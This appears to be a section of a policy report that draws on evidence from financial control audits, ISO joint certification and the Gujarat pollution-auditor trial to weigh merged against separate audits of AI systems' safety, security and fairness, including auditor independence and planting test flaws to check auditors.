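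When a company loses its exemption, its auditor has to add a control audit. In a sample of 98 companies between 2019 and 2023, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, possibly because some companies pay for an early check of their controls. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all public companies. In an earlier study that GAO reviewed, fees rose by more than 50% for companies that made the change between 2004 and 2007, when the rules were new.

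These figures measure the cost of a second examination by the same firm, but they don't measure how much companies save by merging audits. Auditors rarely list a separate fee for the control audit, so outsiders can't easily compare its price with the price of a stand-alone audit.

One part of a merged audit can also grow much faster than the company. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that their standard had not changed since 2007.

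In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, proposed exempting many more of them from the control audit. The SEC estimates that 26.7% of registered companies would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Georgiev, a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, puts the number at about 1,600, or 58% of the companies that now need the audit (Georgiev, 2026). GE Vernova, whose publicly held shares are worth $144 billion, would be exempt because it has reported as a separate company for less than five years. Lawmakers who found a merged AI audit too expensive could likewise keep one part and drop another.

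### One audit firm or two

Some Chinese companies hire one firm to audit their accounts and another to audit their controls, which lets researchers compare merged and separate audits directly. Gunn, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Better to Kill Two Birds with One Stone?*, found that separate firms did better control audits. Companies that used separate firms paid more for the control audit but less for the two audits combined. Gunn and colleagues note that people had commonly assumed the opposite without testing it.

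A firm that audits only the controls doesn't have to defend an opinion on the accounts, which might explain why control audits were better when a separate firm did them. But companies chose whether to hire one firm or two, so those with separate auditors may have differed in other ways.

Dang and Fang (2022) found that companies in China between 2011 and 2015 had more reliable accounts when one auditor did a merged audit. They judged reliability by how much unexplained income the companies reported from outside their main business. The evidence on efficiency was mixed. The finding on reliability doesn't necessarily contradict that of Gunn and colleagues, who measured the quality of the control audit, because one firm may do a better job on the accounts while paying less attention to the controls.

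*Effort Allocation in Integrated Audits and Implications for Financial Reporting Quality* (2025), a study from Xiamen University, examined how auditors divide their effort between a company's controls and its accounts, using 9,094 annual observations of Chinese companies from 2012 to 2019. The accounts were less reliable where auditors put more effort than expected into the controls and less into the accounts. The researchers conclude that disclosing separate fees for the two audits gives readers useful information. The report of a merged AI audit could similarly list the hours spent on safety, security and fairness. Microsoft does not do this for its red team.

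American evidence suggests that a mistake in one audit can damage the other. Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson (2019), in *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits*, compared small public companies that had merged audits of their internal controls and accounts with ones that had only their accounts audited. Between 2007 and 2013, material misstatements were more likely at the companies with merged audits. Bhaskar and colleagues also found evidence that poor control audits harmed the audits of the accounts.

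The payment example shows how this could happen. Suppose the auditor would check 200 payments without relying on the controls, but only 50 after deciding that the controls work. If 2% of payments are in fact wrong, the chance of finding at least one bad payment falls from 98% to 64%:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Auditors sometimes misjudge controls. In 2013 the PCAOB disclosed that 15% of the control audits it had inspected were ineffective (Schroeder and Shepardson, 2016, *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality?*). GAO cites a study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. The study found that auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of these companies in the period of the errors or the year before, and had given the other 66% a favourable opinion.

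An AI auditor could make the same kind of mistake with a developer's change log. If the log wrongly shows that nobody has altered the model since the fairness test, the auditor may skip a necessary retest.

Other studies of American companies are more favourable to the control audit:

- The University of Kansas' *Controversial internal control audits improve operational efficiency for small firms, study finds* (2022) reports that small companies with control audits ran more efficiently than those with only a management report. The sample covered companies worth up to $150 million between 2007 and 2019.
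- *Do Small Firms Benefit from Auditor Attestation of Internal Control Effectiveness?* found that abnormal revenues, a warning sign of unreliable accounts, were lower by about 1.5% of total assets at small companies with control audits.
- Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) examined companies that had claimed effective controls. Those with only a management report later corrected their accounts at a 46% higher rate than those with an auditor's report.

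These studies compare two audits with one, so any benefit may come from the extra examination rather than from merging the two. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017) also concludes that for smaller companies, management's own report may be a cost-effective substitute for the control audit.

Corrections to accounts are an imperfect measure of audit quality because companies correct only the errors that someone finds. SEC figures quoted by GAO show that, from 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of small companies exempt from control audits made material corrections each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had these audits. The rate was 1.5% for the largest companies, which also have control audits, and 4% for young exempt companies. A company's size and age may therefore affect its likelihood of making corrections more than a control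 audit does.

### How a single report changes the reader's response

Auditors who find a material weakness in a company's internal controls but no serious error in its accounts can publish their opinions on the two in one report or separately. Chung, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Market reactions to the internal control reporting presentation format*, studied how share prices responded between 2007 and 2017. A combined report softened the negative reaction, but only for the more serious kind of weakness, which affects controls across the whole company. Chung and colleagues had predicted this from psychological research, reasoning that good news would dilute the bad.

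A hurried buyer of an AI system may be at least as easy to reassure as investors, who have money at stake and can hire analysts. The fictional hiring model's profile listed its security failure last, after the safety and fairness results. An auditor could reduce the danger of false reassurance by listing failures first.

In a merged audit, a problem found while forming one opinion can also inform another. Goh's *Auditor reporting under Section 404* found that, among companies in financial difficulty, auditors were more likely to express doubt about a company's survival when they had reported a material weakness in its controls. Two separate firms could use each other's findings this way only if they exchanged them in time.

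### Joint certification against several ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for managing parts of an organisation's work, such as quality (ISO 9001), environmental impact (ISO 14001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001). A company can have a certifier audit it against several of these at once. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose members accredit certifiers, limits how much time this can save. Under its rules (IAF, 2023), the certifier adds up the time each standard would need by itself and may cut the total by at most 20%. If three standards need ten days each, the certifier may cut the total from 30 days to 24.

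The savings come mainly from shared administration. The team holds one opening and one closing meeting, writes one report, and checks common procedures such as document control once. A complicated combined audit may need more than 30 days.

The size of the reduction depends on how far the company has merged its own management systems and on how many of the standards each auditor is qualified for. The IAF scores the team as follows:

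team score = 100 × [(X₁ − 1) + (X₂ − 1) + … + (Xₙ − 1)] / [Z × (Y − 1)]

X₁ is the number of relevant standards for which the first auditor is qualified, and so on for the others. Z is the number of auditors and Y the number of standards. For a company with fully merged systems, the rules give these results:

| Team of three auditors | Team score | Largest reduction | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
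| Each qualified for one standard | 0% | 0% | 30 |
| One qualified for all three, one for two and one for one | 50% | 10% | 27 |
| Each qualified for all three | 100% | 20% | 24 |

The rules for integrated management system audits allow no reduction in audit time for a team of three specialists, and a merged AI audit would usually need specialists. The rules don't cover tests of AI models, but the hiring audit also saved work only where one run could be used for two tests.

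The 20% is an agreed maximum reduction in audit time, not a measured saving, and certifiers have reason to claim as much of it as they can. European Accreditation's *Applicability of IAF MD11* includes a question about a certifier that took the 20% reduction for a combined ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 audit while accredited for only ISO 9001. Another question to European Accreditation concerns an audit that other rules had already shortened by 30%. A further 20% reduction would bring the total cut to 44% (1 − 0.70 × 0.80).

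The rules on coverage are stricter. The team as a whole must be competent in every standard, although its leader needs to be competent in only one. The certifier must audit all the applicable requirements of each standard and link every finding to the standard it concerns. It must also consider whether a failure under one standard affects compliance with the others. If the company loses one certificate, the certifier must investigate how this affects the rest.

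AI auditors could adopt these coverage rules almost unchanged. After finding the hidden-text weakness in the hiring model, for example, they would have to ask whether hidden text could also put false statements into summaries. Answering that would require a safety test on CVs containing attacks, which neither the ordinary safety sample nor a count of successful attacks provides.

### What AI management certificates cover

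ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. A company can combine its ISO/IEC 42001 audit with one for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, because the two share elements such as policies, internal audits and management reviews. If the security audit needs ten days and the AI audit eight, two auditors qualified for both standards could finish in as little as 14.4 days under the rules of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). A security specialist working with an AI specialist would need the full 18.

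Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has applied to certifiers of AI management systems since July 2025. It adds competence criteria for their staff because the market is new, according to *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses special challenges. An auditor who knows all four areas well may still be unable to calculate how many CVs are needed to compare groups.

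IEC (2025), the co-publisher of ISO/IEC 42006, describes certification as covering an organisation's AI management system. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 27001 certification tests a model. An auditor can ask the vendor of a hiring tool how it assesses bias, read its records and interview its staff without running any CVs through the model. The vendor may have tested the model thoroughly, but a buyer would have to see those results separately.

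The same limit applies to information security. Paradox.ai passed an ISO 27001 audit six years before researchers guessed a staff password for its McDonald's hiring site. A joint certificate could show that a company has procedures for both AI and security, but not whether an applicant can cheat the model or whether the model treats men and women equally.

### A larger contract and a more dependent auditor

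An auditor chosen and paid by the organization it audits may lose future work by reporting bad news, and merging several audits into one contract increases the potential loss. Suppose a developer pays $200,000 each for safety, security and fairness tests, and each auditing firm earns $5 million a year. If three firms share the work, the fairness auditor risks 4% of its income by reporting a serious bias. If one firm does all three tests, it risks $600,000, or 12% of its income, by reporting the same bias.

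Some evidence from accounting fits this worry. *Incumbent audit firm-provided tax services and clients with low financial reporting quality* found that, among American companies with misstated accounts, those that paid higher tax-related fees were less likely to disclose weaknesses in their controls. This suggests that problems went unacknowledged when the auditor also sold tax services. *Internal Control Audit Fee and Internal Control Audit Quality* suggests that companies may use high control-audit fees to buy favourable opinions.

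An auditor that does more work for a client can also become better informed about it. *The impact of benefit plan audits on the financial statement audit* found that companies using one firm to audit both their employee benefit plans and their accounts had fewer misstatements and faster reports. It also found signs of closer bonds between auditor and client and higher costs of switching to another firm. In the Xiamen study, shifting effort from the accounts to the controls did less harm at clients that mattered more to the auditor, perhaps because the auditor had more to lose from a public failure.

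Companies chose the arrangements in these studies, so the studies can't show how much of the difference is due to dependence. To measure that, researchers have to change the auditors' incentives.

### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines environmental audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there with high pollution potential must be audited every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who measures air and water pollution in three seasons and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

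The state already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at one factory, and it could remove auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

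- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that factories under the old system reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

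Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from selecting better auditors.

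Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary. The dirtiest factories made the largest reductions, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst violations.

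The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They have some evidence from outside the random comparison that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes support each other. Without repeat measurements, for instance, a factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen.

### Using the Gujarat reforms for AI audits

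A regulator could try all four changes with AI auditors, but each would be harder to carry out.

| Change in Gujarat | Version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The regulator picks an auditor from an approved list | Few firms can cover safety, security and fairness |
| Central payment | Developers pay fixed fees into a common fund | The work varies much more between AI systems than between textile factories |
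| Repeat measurements | A second team repeats some of the tests | The developer has to preserve the tested version |
| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more when the second team confirms their results | Two honest security teams may find different attacks |

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms working in its first year, all trained to take the same measurements. A regulator could more easily assign a separate AI specialist to each kind of testing and appoint a lead auditor to combine their work. Each specialist would then depend less on any one developer, but the regulator would have to make sure that the specialists exchanged results.

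Repeat tests would be a good check on the safety and fairness work. A second team could run 600 of the hiring audit's 3,000 CVs through the preserved model, check the summaries again and recalculate the selection rates. Repeat tests would be a poor check on the security work, because if the second team finds a new attack, the first may have been lazy, dishonest or just unlucky.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could help: whoever commissions the work secretly changes something at random and checks whether the agent reports it. A regulator could give auditors a copy of the hiring model with a planted weakness, such as a hidden phrase that gets any CV shortlisted, and plant false statements and a gap between men and women in other copies. Auditors who missed the planted flaws would lose pay or future assignments. The regulator could also give the same copies to merged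 teams and to separate specialists and count the flaws each group found, a direct comparison that the accounting studies lack.

The regulator would need to score each area separately. In Gujarat, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and scaled the differences. They averaged these for water and for air, then averaged the two results. As published, this formula would give a perfect score to an auditor whose water readings were one unit too low and whose air readings were one unit too high:

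(−1 + 1) / 2 = 0

An AI auditor could similarly make up for missed security flaws with careful fairness work if the regulator averaged the two.

More truthful reports might also lead to less change in AI than they did in Gujarat. Factories there had legal pollution limits and a regulator that often punished violations when it had evidence of them. New York's law on hiring tools sets no pass mark, and the EU AI Act lets providers choose many of their own thresholds. An honest auditor can report that a model shortlists 40 women for every 50 men, but the developer has less reason to change the model if nobody has decided whether that is too few.
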